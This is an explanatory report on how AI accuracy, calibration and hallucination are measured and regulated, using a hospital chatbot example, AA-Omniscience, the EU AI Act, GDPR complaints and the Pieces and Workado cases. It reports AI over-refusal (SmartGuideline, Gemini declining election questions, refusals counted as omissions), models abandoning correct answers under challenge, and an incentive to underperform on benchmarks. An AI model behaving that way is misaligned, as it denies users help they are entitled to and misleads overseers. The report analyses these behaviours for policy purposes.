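| 99% | 500 | 480 | 96% |
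| 90% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| 70% | 200 | 130 | 65% |

The chatbot is overconfident at every level, by three, five and five percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers, is four points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error. Even with an average gap of only four points, the chatbot made 20 errors in the top group, where its stated confidence implies five and a nurse is least likely to check the answers.

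An average can also hide a subject in which the model is badly overconfident. Suppose another version gives 1,000 answers at "90% sure" and 900 are right, so its calibration looks perfect. But 800 of the answers concern adults, and 760 of those are right (95%), while the other 200 concern children's doses, and only 140 are right (70%). A nurse on a children's ward who reads "90% sure" will get a wrong answer three times as often as she expects.

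Accuracy can differ greatly between subjects. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, AI models' accuracy on climate change questions fell to 33.8% on policy analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026). That figure does not measure calibration, but a model that was equally confident in all its climate answers would be far too sure of those on policy.

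Good calibration in every subject would not make the chatbot safe. If it gives 1,000 doses with 95% confidence and 950 are right, its confidence is accurate, but it has still given 50 wrong doses. The percentage also does not show how serious those errors are, a limitation that Kalai and colleagues accept in their own scoring rule.

### Wording, percentages and probabilities

An AI system can express confidence through its wording or as a stated percentage. It also calculates probabilities internally, which users do not normally see. These three measures of confidence can differ for the same answer.

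Most users judge how far to trust an answer by its wording, which is a poor guide. When the consumer group Which? asked Microsoft's Copilot about passengers' rights when a flight is cancelled or delayed, Copilot wrongly said that they are always entitled to a full refund. The word "always" made the false answer sound more certain. Li and colleagues cite research that finds little connection between the wording of LLMs' answers and the models' internal workings.

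Models can also stop sounding confident without being given any new evidence. IBTimes UK reports that all 15 models in the climate study eventually gave up correct answers when users challenged them. A doctor who asks a model "Are you sure?" may therefore learn more about its tendency to agree than about whether its answer is correct.

The wording of a question also affects whether models abstain. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, combined parts of real names into more than 62,000 terms and names, such as the medical-sounding "Convulorrhea", that do not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Six fairly small models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether a term existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant, which implies that it exists. Larger models also failed to abstain on some of these questions. However, some of the invented terms are close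 to real things, so an attempt to explain them is not necessarily nonsense. "Levamisole dermatitis", for example, joins a real drug to a real kind of skin complaint.

Confidence stated as a percentage is easier to check than confidence expressed in words, provided that somebody collects the percentages. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult academic questions, models are prompted to give a confidence score with every answer. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the company reports an overall score on the benchmark and separate scores for reasoning and knowledge questions. It doesn't report a calibration figure, although the prompt requests the confidence scores needed to calculate one.

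An LLM's internal probabilities are those it assigns, at each step, to every possible next piece of text. On a multiple-choice question, a tester with access to the model can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023 and found the probabilities well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result shows that training for better answers can damage calibration.

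For open questions, internal probabilities are harder to use because the model divides them among the many ways of phrasing the same answer. Testers can instead ask a question repeatedly and see whether the answers agree. When a model gave three different birthdays for Kalai, the disagreement was a clear warning not to trust its answer. Agreement proves less, since a model can repeat the same mistake. DeepSeek-V3 counted the letter D ten times and was wrong every time.

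Many people trust AI answers anyway. TechRound reports that 51% of UK adults in a Which? survey said they used AI to search for information on the web. Nearly half of those users trusted the results to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. The survey does not show whether frequent use creates trust or trusting people use AI more. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow bad advice from automated systems because they overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

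Automation bias may grow as systems become more accurate, a risk that Li and colleagues include in what they call the accuracy paradox. They argue from theory and do not measure the effect, and they do not want developers to stop improving accuracy. It is also uncertain whether showing users a confidence percentage would make them more careful. A maker that relies on one should test whether nurses check answers marked "70% sure" more often than those marked "99% sure".

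### What AA-Omniscience counts as a hallucination

AA-Omniscience is one of the few prominent benchmarks that subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark with 6,000 questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 on 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. The models have no search or other tools, so the benchmark tests what they learned in training. Another LLM grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

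The main result, the net score, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This is Kalai's rule with t = 0.5, so a model gains by answering whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, in November 2026. It therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly and must have answered the remaining 9% only partly or not at all.

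The page also gives a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly. Claude Fable 5.2's rate is about 12/21, or 57%, but a reader who took that to mean that 57% of its answers were false would be wrong by a factor of nearly five. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, at 4%. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", but the model hallucinated on a smaller share of all questions. Voss puts it among the models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so it hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of all questions (4.2% of the remaining 55%).

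Artificial Analysis's definition is sensible because it isolates what a model does when it lacks the right answer. But the hallucination rate can rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions it had declined or only partly answered, and nothing else changed, it would make the same number of errors. Yet its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%, because all its remaining failures would be incorrect answers.

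A low rate does not show that a model knows much, either. The third-lowest rate on the page, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Kalai and colleagues note that a small model can more easily recognise its limits. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

The choice of penalty can also change which product scores highest. At t = 0.9, where each error loses nine points, Claude Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29. On Voss's figures, Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 45 − 9 × 2.3, or about 24. This does not show that Gemini is the safer model, because Claude might have declined more questions if it had been told of the heavier penalty. The threshold therefore has to suit the use, and the model should be told what it is in advance.

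Models have improved quickly by these measures. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly when the benchmark appeared in November 2025. By April 2026, the best accuracy was 57%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on version 1.1. That score is not directly comparable with earlier ones, because version 1.1 drops questions that had become too easy, which makes it harder for most models. Artificial Analysis found almost no difference between scores on published and unpublished questions across 86 models, which suggests that contamination is not inflating the scores much.

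Part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for has therefore happened. The company's overall Intelligence Index, a well-known ranking of models, weights accuracy on AA-Omniscience at 10% and the hallucination rate at 5%. Neither measure applies to the hospital chatbot, which can look up the patient's record. Search should reduce errors, but under ordinary scoring a model still gains by guessing when its search finds nothing.

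### Full Fact's daily questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tests chatbots in a way that is closer to how the public uses them. For its first benchmark report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, it put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Staff then assessed the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

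The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact judged the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency includes whether a chatbot admits uncertainty and cites good sources, and civic responsibility includes balance on political questions.

Full Fact found that many answers were reliable and that no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods associated with the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as though they applied in all four nations. Such an answer would count as correct under an answer key that listed only the English rule, even though it would mislead a reader in Scotland. Chatbots also gave inconsistent answers in a few cases.

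The report cannot provide an error rate for chatbots in general because it used only 22 questions, which Full Fact chose itself. Asking a question on 70 days doesn't produce 70 independent questions, but it does reveal instability that a test on a single day would miss. The findings on timeliness also mean that calibration can go out of date. A chatbot that was right to be 99% sure of a benefit rate in March may be wrong to be 99% sure of it in May. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the full results, which will let others check its judgements.

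### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could start by asking makers to report right, partly right, wrong and declined answers separately, each as a share of all questions. Anyone could then recalculate the score with a different penalty, or compare two "hallucination rates" that use different denominators. Jung and Gonen, for example, define the hallucination rate as the share of questions about invented terms on which the model fails to abstain, so their figures don't measure the same thing as those of Artificial Analysis.

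The regulator could also ask for a calibration table for each important type of use, such as adult doses, children's doses and allergies. The number of answers in each group matters as much as the percentage. By the 3/n rule, a maker that claims 99% accuracy for its most confident answers on children's doses needs about 300 such answers without an error to support the claim at 95% confidence. Testing each use separately would multiply the cost for a product with dozens of uses, but a regulator can limit the tables to uses where an error could cause serious harm.

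Li and colleagues report that Sweden's data protection authority lists confidence thresholds and human review among the ways to reduce false output.

For some products, reporting error and abstention rates separately adds little. If a programmer runs every piece of AI-written code through reliable tests before using it, a wrong attempt wastes only time, and it makes sense to let the model guess. The case for penalizing wrong answers is much stronger when a person acts on the answer directly.

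The main objection to penalties is that they produce too many refusals. The calibration table for the hospital chatbot shows what different thresholds would cost:

| The chatbot answers | Wrong answers | Declined | Declined answers that would have been right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every question | 135 | 0 | 0 |
| At 90% confidence or more | 65 | 200 | 130 |
| Only at 99% confidence | 20 | 500 | 385 |

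The strictest setting prevents 115 wrong answers and withholds 385 right ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the nurse does next. If she looks up the dose in a reliable reference book, the refusal delays her by a few minutes. If she has no time and guesses, or asks a general chatbot on her phone, the refusal may leave the patient worse off. Wu's finding that doing nothing can cause severe harm applies here. The clinical tool SmartGuideline also refused too often.

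Refusals are not always selective. Jung and Gonen found that models which declined more questions about invented terms also tended to decline more questions about real ones. Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* found that Google's Gemini often declined to answer questions about the 2024 UK general election in the two weeks before the vote. Those refusals probably did little damage, because voters could easily find a polling station's opening hours elsewhere. A refusal could do more harm when a chatbot searches a patient's record, because the patient's allergies may not be recorded anywhere else.

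A regulator can check for this by drawing a random sample of the questions the chatbot declined and having clinicians look for the answers in the patients' records. If they find the answer, the refusal is an omission and should count as an error by the chatbot.

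## The European Union's rules: accuracy as a legal duty

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes accuracy a legal duty for some AI systems. Their makers must measure how well the systems work and publish the results, but the Act sets no minimum score. The makers choose the measure and the pass mark, and in many cases decide whether their own systems have passed.

The duty covers only high-risk systems, those that could significantly affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, and it covers tools that rank job applicants. Annex I lists existing product laws, and an AI system is high-risk if one of these laws covers it and requires an outside body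 to assess it before sale, as is usually the case for AI medical devices.

### What counts as accurate enough

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout a system's life. In the instructions for use, makers must declare that level and the metrics they used. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks, but makers do not have to submit benchmark scores. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it unclear whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

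When the Commission asked for technical standards to support the Act, it defined "accuracy" as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than the percentage of right answers. Under an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, the appropriate level of accuracy depends on the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so a level that is acceptable today may be too low once better systems exist.

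Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use skin cancer to show why the percentage alone is not enough. One app claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. If two people in 1,000 have melanoma, a program that always answers "no melanoma" is also 99.8% accurate, and it never finds a cancer. Suppose two better apps each examine 10,000 people, of whom 20 have melanoma:

| Result | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
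| Melanomas found | 10 | 19 |
| Melanomas missed | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 0 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 99.9% | 98.0% |

App A is more accurate, but most patients would rather use App B. Choosing between them requires a value judgement about how much harm 200 needless referrals do compared with nine more missed cancers. The Act leaves that judgement to the maker, who must list its metrics in the technical documentation and justify them, so an inspector can at least challenge the justification. The maker must also give the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups of people.

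### The missing accuracy standard

EU product laws usually state the result a product must achieve and leave the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but companies do so because authorities then presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard provides this "presumption of conformity" only after the Commission has reviewed it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

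The first standard for the AI Act came out in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management systems, the procedures a company uses to organise its work. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology rules, gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. A chatbot maker that follows EN 18286 can show that it has orderly procedures for testing and correcting its product, but it gets no presumption that the chatbot is accurate.

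The accuracy standard is much further behind. An earlier draft covered both accuracy and robustness, and its comment period closed in January 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute ISS. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed a transparency standard under that draft's number and no general standard on accuracy. The German standards body DIN opened a new project, "Part 4: Accuracy", on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* page.

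That standard probably won't contain a pass mark either. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page lists the standard's planned content as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for every sector. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to explain how to select and validate metrics while leaving the hard choices to makers. No single figure could suit both a melanoma app and a tool that ranks job applicants. But without figures for particular uses, two makers of similar chatbots can both follow the standard while setting very different limits. Civil aviation, by contrast, has numerical targets for failures.

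### The hospital chatbot's route to the market

If the maker of the hospital chatbot declared that it helps doctors and nurses choose treatments and doses, the chatbot would almost certainly be a medical device that needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It would therefore be high-risk under Annex I. If the maker declared only that the chatbot books appointments, Article 15 would probably not apply.

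Article 9, on risk management, requires the maker to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The maker must also test the chatbot against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has set in advance. Suppose it sets a limit of one dangerous dose error in 1,000 answers. By the 3/n rule, it would need about 3,000 realistic cases without such an error to support that limit at 95% confidence. But the Act does not set the limit or the confidence level, so a competitor could choose a limit of one in 100 and test 300 cases.

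The maker also needs information from the company that supplies the underlying language model. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the two companies to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will provide.

The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure by which a maker shows before sale that its product meets the legal requirements. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of its assessment under the medical device law. Under Annex VII of the Act, the body can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the maker's tests do not satisfy it. It could ask why the limit is one in 1,000, whether the cases included children, and whether the reviewers counted omissions, but it would have no official figure to compare the answers with.

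Nobody outside the company has to ask these questions before a tool that ranks job applicants is sold. Most makers of Annex III systems assess their own products. Only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can currently involve a notified body. The first outside check may come from a national market surveillance authority once the tool is in use. The authority can fine a maker that breaks the rules up to €15 million, or 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher.

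| Where a number is required | Who chooses it | Who checks it before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Test metrics and thresholds | The maker | A notified body for the chatbot; the maker itself for the recruitment tool |
| Expected accuracy, overall and for particular groups | The maker, who must justify its metrics | The same |
| Accuracy declared in the instructions | The maker | The same |

Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers of high-risk AI products can do this only if standards or official specifications cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until an accuracy standard exists, they therefore cannot do this unless the Commission issues its own specifications.

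### When the rules apply

Nobody has to comply with Article 15 yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I, but the standards and the national authorities were not ready. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under existing product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
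| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market get further relief. If the maker sells the first copy of its chatbot in July 2028, it can keep selling the same design to private hospitals without ever meeting Article 15, although the medical device law still applies. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Replacing the underlying language model would probably count, but the Omnibus does not say so.

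By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product laws already give protection equal to the AI Act's. It can then limit the Act's matching duties, including those on accuracy, as long as the overall level of protection stays the same.

### Duties that do not depend on a score

Under the Act, a high-risk system with an excellent accuracy score can still break several other rules. The text therefore does not support Li and colleagues' claim that the Act treats accuracy as a sufficient safeguard.

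If the chatbot answers 99% of questions correctly but sometimes leaves out a penicillin allergy, Article 9 requires the maker to treat that omission as a separate risk and reduce it, however high the chatbot's average accuracy. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, including by ignoring or overriding its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, so the maker must keep collecting and analysing data about the chatbot's performance after sale. Hospitals must monitor it too.

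These duties also have weaknesses. The maker draws up the list of risks that the notified body sees, so a danger missing from the list may also be missing from the tests. Human review can weaken with use, as it did with the medical note-taker TORTUS. The Omnibus dropped the plan for a compulsory template for monitoring after sale, and the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. This lets makers adapt their monitoring to the product but will make their plans harder to compare.

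The Act distinguishes accuracy from safety, but the people who apply it could still confuse them. A percentage is easier to produce and check than a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that compliance testing may come to resemble testing in machine learning research, which serves mainly to compare models. The danger is greatest when makers assess their own systems, since nobody else has to read their reasoning before the systems are sold.

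A larger gap lies outside the high-risk category, where Article 15 does not apply. Li and colleagues describe an Air Canada chatbot that wrongly told a passenger he could claim a discount after flying. The Act would impose no accuracy duty on an ordinary customer service chatbot like that one. However, Li and colleagues overstate the gap in two ways. They write that Article 15 covers only Annex III, although it also covers Annex I products. They also give the evaluation of CVs as an unregulated use, but Annex III explicitly includes the evaluation of job candidates.

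### Benchmarks for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as the LLM inside the hospital chatbot. These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Under them, regulators use benchmarks to decide which models need closer supervision.

Under Article 51, a model poses "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this when training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the Commission can change. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power. Annex XIII lists what it should consider, including the model's size, number of users and results on capability benchmarks.

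A high score therefore gives a developer more duties, whereas a maker seeking approval hopes a high score will help. This is a sounder use of benchmarks, because many of them measure general capability fairly well. It also gives developers that want to avoid supervision an incentive to score low, which may be one reason to keep a threshold based on computing power as well.

Article 55 requires the developer of a model in this category to evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack. The Act sets no pass mark here either. The developer runs the evaluation, and the Commission's AI Office supervises it.

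Li and colleagues object that risk does not rise in step with computing power, and that a small, unsupervised model can mislead people just as badly. They add that the code of practice for these models lists dangers such as cybercrime and chemical weapons but not hallucination. Computing power is a poor guide to how often a model hallucinates. But Article 51 is meant to identify models that could cause harm on a very large scale, and the Commission can also designate smaller ones, which partly answers the objection. The hospital should not treat an Article 55 evaluation as evidence about doses, because a model can pass every test for help with chemical weapons and still recommend too much paracetamol for a child.

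### False statements about real people

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. This rule applies to ordinary chatbots as well as high-risk systems. The AI Act is concerned with a system's performance over many cases, but under the GDPR a person can complain about a single false statement about them, such as a wrong birthday, even if the chatbot gives the right birthday for 999 other people.

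The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this principle to challenge ChatGPT. The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that a public figure asked the chatbot for his own birthday and repeatedly got a wrong answer. According to noyb, OpenAI refused to correct or erase the data and said correction was impossible. The group asked the Austrian data protection authority to investigate.

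noyb filed the second complaint in Norway in March 2025. A man had asked ChatGPT what it knew about him, and it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his children and tried to murder the third. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model so that it stops producing such results. In the Law Society Gazette's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim*, noyb's lawyer Kleanthi Sardeli argues that a disclaimer does not excuse a company from the law.

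Li and colleagues explain why correction is difficult. The GDPR assumes that somebody can find a wrong entry and change it, as a bank can change a customer's address. An LLM has no such entry for a person's birthday and may give a different date each time it is asked, as one did for Kalai's. But a developer that cannot correct a fact may still be able to stop the model from guessing. Part of the Austrian complaint was that ChatGPT gave wrong dates for the man's birthday instead of saying it did not have the information. Abstaining would have avoided those errors, but it would not settle whether OpenAI must also erase what the model learned about him.

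Neither complaint has yet clarified the law. The Irish data protection authority took the lead on the Norwegian case in June 2025, and noyb's case page still listed it as pending in early 2026. In a separate case, Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024 for several GDPR breaches connected with ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* counts this as the only such fine in Europe and reports that the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. The annulment does not establish that false statements by chatbots are lawful.

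The accuracy principle is easier to apply to the hospital chatbot because the hospital can compare its summaries with the patient's record. If a summary wrongly says that a patient smokes, the hospital can correct it. The GDPR's test is still narrower than a test for hallucinations, because an unsupported statement that happens to be true is accurate personal data.

### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues object more generally to rules built around accuracy. They argue that a more accurate system can do more harm because people check it less, which they call the accuracy paradox. They write that even an error rate of 0.1% or 0.2% could be a serious problem in medicine or law, because users cannot tell which answers are wrong.

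Simple arithmetic shows when this could happen. The number of errors that get through is the number the chatbot makes multiplied by the share that staff fail to catch. Suppose the maker improves the chatbot twice, and staff check it less each time:

| Version | Errors per 1,000 answers | Share that staff miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Improved | 50 | 60% | 30 |
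| Much improved | 10 | 100% | 10 |

The improved version makes half as many errors, but more of them reach patients, so the paradox is possible. It has a limit, because staff cannot miss more errors than the chatbot makes. Once the chatbot makes fewer than 20 errors per 1,000 answers, fewer reach patients than with the original version, even if nobody checks the answers. Total harm could still rise if staff used the chatbot much more often or if the remaining errors were more severe.

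The evidence that Li and colleagues cite makes the drop in checking plausible but does not show how large it is. In a survey of people who use AI at work, those with more confidence in it reported thinking less critically about its output, but the survey cannot show that better accuracy caused this. In another study, GPT-4 with personal information about people was better than human opponents at changing their minds. This shows that an AI system can be persuasive, but persuasiveness is separate from accuracy.

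They sometimes treat the two as the same. They suggest that pressure for accuracy leads developers to make answers more fluent and confident, since this is the easiest way to seem reliable. That may well happen if people score answers by how much they like them. It is much less likely if an inspector compares each dose with the patient's record, because good writing doesn't make a wrong dose match the record.

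They are more convincing about answers that mislead without being false. If several drugs would suit a patient equally well and the chatbot always recommends the one its maker is paid to promote, every statement it makes could be true, so no accuracy score would reveal the problem. A regulator would have to look at the pattern of recommendations and at who pays the maker.

The paradox also raises a difficulty for Article 15, which requires makers to declare their systems' accuracy to the people who use them. A nurse who reads "99% accurate" in the instructions may check the system's answers less. The maker could test this before sale by giving two groups of nurses the same simulated cases, with errors planted in the answers, and showing the accuracy figure to only one group. It could then count how many errors each group catches.

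## Texas and Pieces Technologies: an advertised error rate

A company that advertises an accuracy figure may have to defend it under ordinary consumer protection law, even where no AI law requires it to publish one. In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, used such a law against Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company. Its software reads hospital patients' records and drafts summaries of their condition and treatment for the staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

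Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. According to the Texas Attorney General's press release on the settlement (2024), investigators found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. Attorney General Paxton did not announce an alternative error rate. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and settled without a fine or an admission.

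### The claim and the denial

The error rate that Pieces advertised fell sharply within about a year. In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that its software had written a million summaries with a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or one in 1,000, which it guaranteed by contract. It also wrote this rate as "<.001". Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) quotes the later claim as "less than 0.001%", which looks almost the same but is 100 times lower. Pieces may have improved that much, and in 2023 it said it was on track for one error in a million summaries, but each lower rate needs a much larger test to support it.

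According to HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, Pieces said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement. It said the agreement dealt only with how it reported hallucination rates and did not mention the safety of its products, and that no evidence indicated the public had ever been at risk. It added that the industry had no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries. In Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company said it supported more oversight of clinical AI and had signed the agreement in good faith to advance that discussion.

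Neither side published enough to settle who was right. "Likely inaccurate" is an investigator's conclusion that no court tested. The replies printed by the two outlets do not include the number of summaries Pieces had checked, which anyone would need to judge the claim.

Pieces had a point about the lack of a common severity scale. Two years later, Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis (2026), in *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, still described structured methods for assessing the risks of AI-written summaries as limited, so they adapted a method from engineering. But even without a common scale, a company can publish its own next to its error rate, and the agreement now requires roughly that.

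### What Pieces must disclose

The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise that closes the state's case without a trial. It lasts five years, although Pieces said the attorney general could end it after one year on request. When the company advertises a metric, benchmark or similar measurement, it must clearly disclose:

- what the metric means
- the method or procedure it used to calculate it

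Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, add that Pieces can have an outside auditor substantiate its metrics instead. Either way, Pieces must not make unsubstantiated claims about the accuracy, testing or monitoring of its products, and it must disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse them.

Customers must also receive documents that cover:

- the data and models Pieces used in training
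- the intended purpose of each product, and any training that staff need
- known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks, such as injury from inaccurate output
- misuses that make errors or harm more likely
- whatever else users need to understand an output and watch for patterns of inaccuracy

The agreement partly concerns safety, whatever the company said about it, because it includes a duty to warn of possible injury. But Paxton's announcement describes no patient who was harmed.

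If Pieces breaks its promise, the breach is prima facie evidence of a violation under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, which is enough to prove the case unless the company rebuts it. Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The state can reopen the matter at any time, and customers keep their right to sue.

### What it takes to support one in 100,000

By the 3/n rule, a company must check about 300,000 representative summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate of one in 100,000 at 95% confidence. One severe hallucination raises the requirement to about 474,000 summaries, and two raise it to about 630,000. The 2023 claim of one in 1,000 required only about 3,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations.

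Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by the time of the agreement, according to Fierce Healthcare, which was enough to test its advertised rate. At exactly that rate, they would contain 54 severe hallucinations. Checking them is the hard part. Clinical Trials Arena reports that in a study by UMass Amherst and the AI company Mendel, a well-trained clinician took an average of 92 minutes to label one AI-generated summary. At that speed, 300,000 summaries would take 460,000 hours, or about 250 people working full time for a year. Reviewers who looked only for severe errors would be faster, but even at ten minutes a summary they would need 50,000 hours.

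An easier method is to count how often doctors correct the summaries. In the 2023 announcement, a chief medical officer at one of the company's client hospitals cited the low percentage of edits as a sign of quality. It could be, but automation bias would also produce a low percentage, because a doctor who doesn't notice an invented allergy won't correct it.

The required sample changes with the assumptions behind it:

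| Assumption | Sample needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| The unit is a summary, and reviewers catch every severe error | 300,000 summaries |
| Reviewers catch 80% of severe errors | 375,000 summaries |
| Reviewers catch half of them | 600,000 summaries |
| The unit is a sentence, with 20 in each summary | 15,000 summaries |
| The unit is a patient | 300,000 patients |

Paxton's announcement gives the rate without a unit. If a summary has 20 sentences, the test needs only a twentieth as many summaries when it counts sentences instead, but the claim is also weaker. One severe error per 100,000 sentences is one per 5,000 summaries, which would mean 1,080 severe errors in 5.4 million summaries instead of 54.

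Counting patients makes the claim stronger. The first million summaries covered about 72,000 patients, or about 14 summaries each. If each summary has an independent one-in-100,000 risk of a severe hallucination, about one patient in 7,200 will have one somewhere in their summaries. The risks may not be independent, because software that misreads a patient's record once may well misread it again. A cautious tester would therefore take one summary per patient, and would need more than four times as many patients as Pieces had covered by August 2023.

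The definition of "severe" can matter even more. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, compares two false statements in a summary of a medical consultation. If the software wrongly writes that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, but the same mistake about the patient's wife probably changes nothing. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, researchers classed a hallucination as major if it affected diagnosis or management. They found 19 hallucinations, 10 of which were major. A company that used "severe" only for errors likely to kill might have counted none of the 19 as severe.

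A review of 300,000 summaries might find 600 hallucinations, of which 300 could change a patient's treatment and none could kill. The maker could then report a rate of one in 500, one in 1,000 or less than one in 100,000, depending on which hallucinations its definition included.

Even "hallucination" is open to interpretation. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians noted 11 instances of wrong or invented information in AI summaries of simulated patient records but labelled only one a hallucination. That summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to "worsening control", when the doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. Pieces defined hallucination broadly, as output that is "incorrect or misleading", which would probably cover all 11, but a reader cannot tell whether a summary that leaves out a blood thinner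 counts as misleading.

No sample, however large, could support a claim of zero errors, although some sellers of legal research tools have advertised theirs as "hallucination-free".

### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought a similar case in 2025 in which the test results are public. Workado sold a detector that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that Workado did not build the model or test it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

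The 98.3% was a real score from the students' tests on academic text, but Workado promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other plain writing, which those tests did not cover. On non-academic text, the best accuracy the students recorded was 74.5%, and the model detected only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

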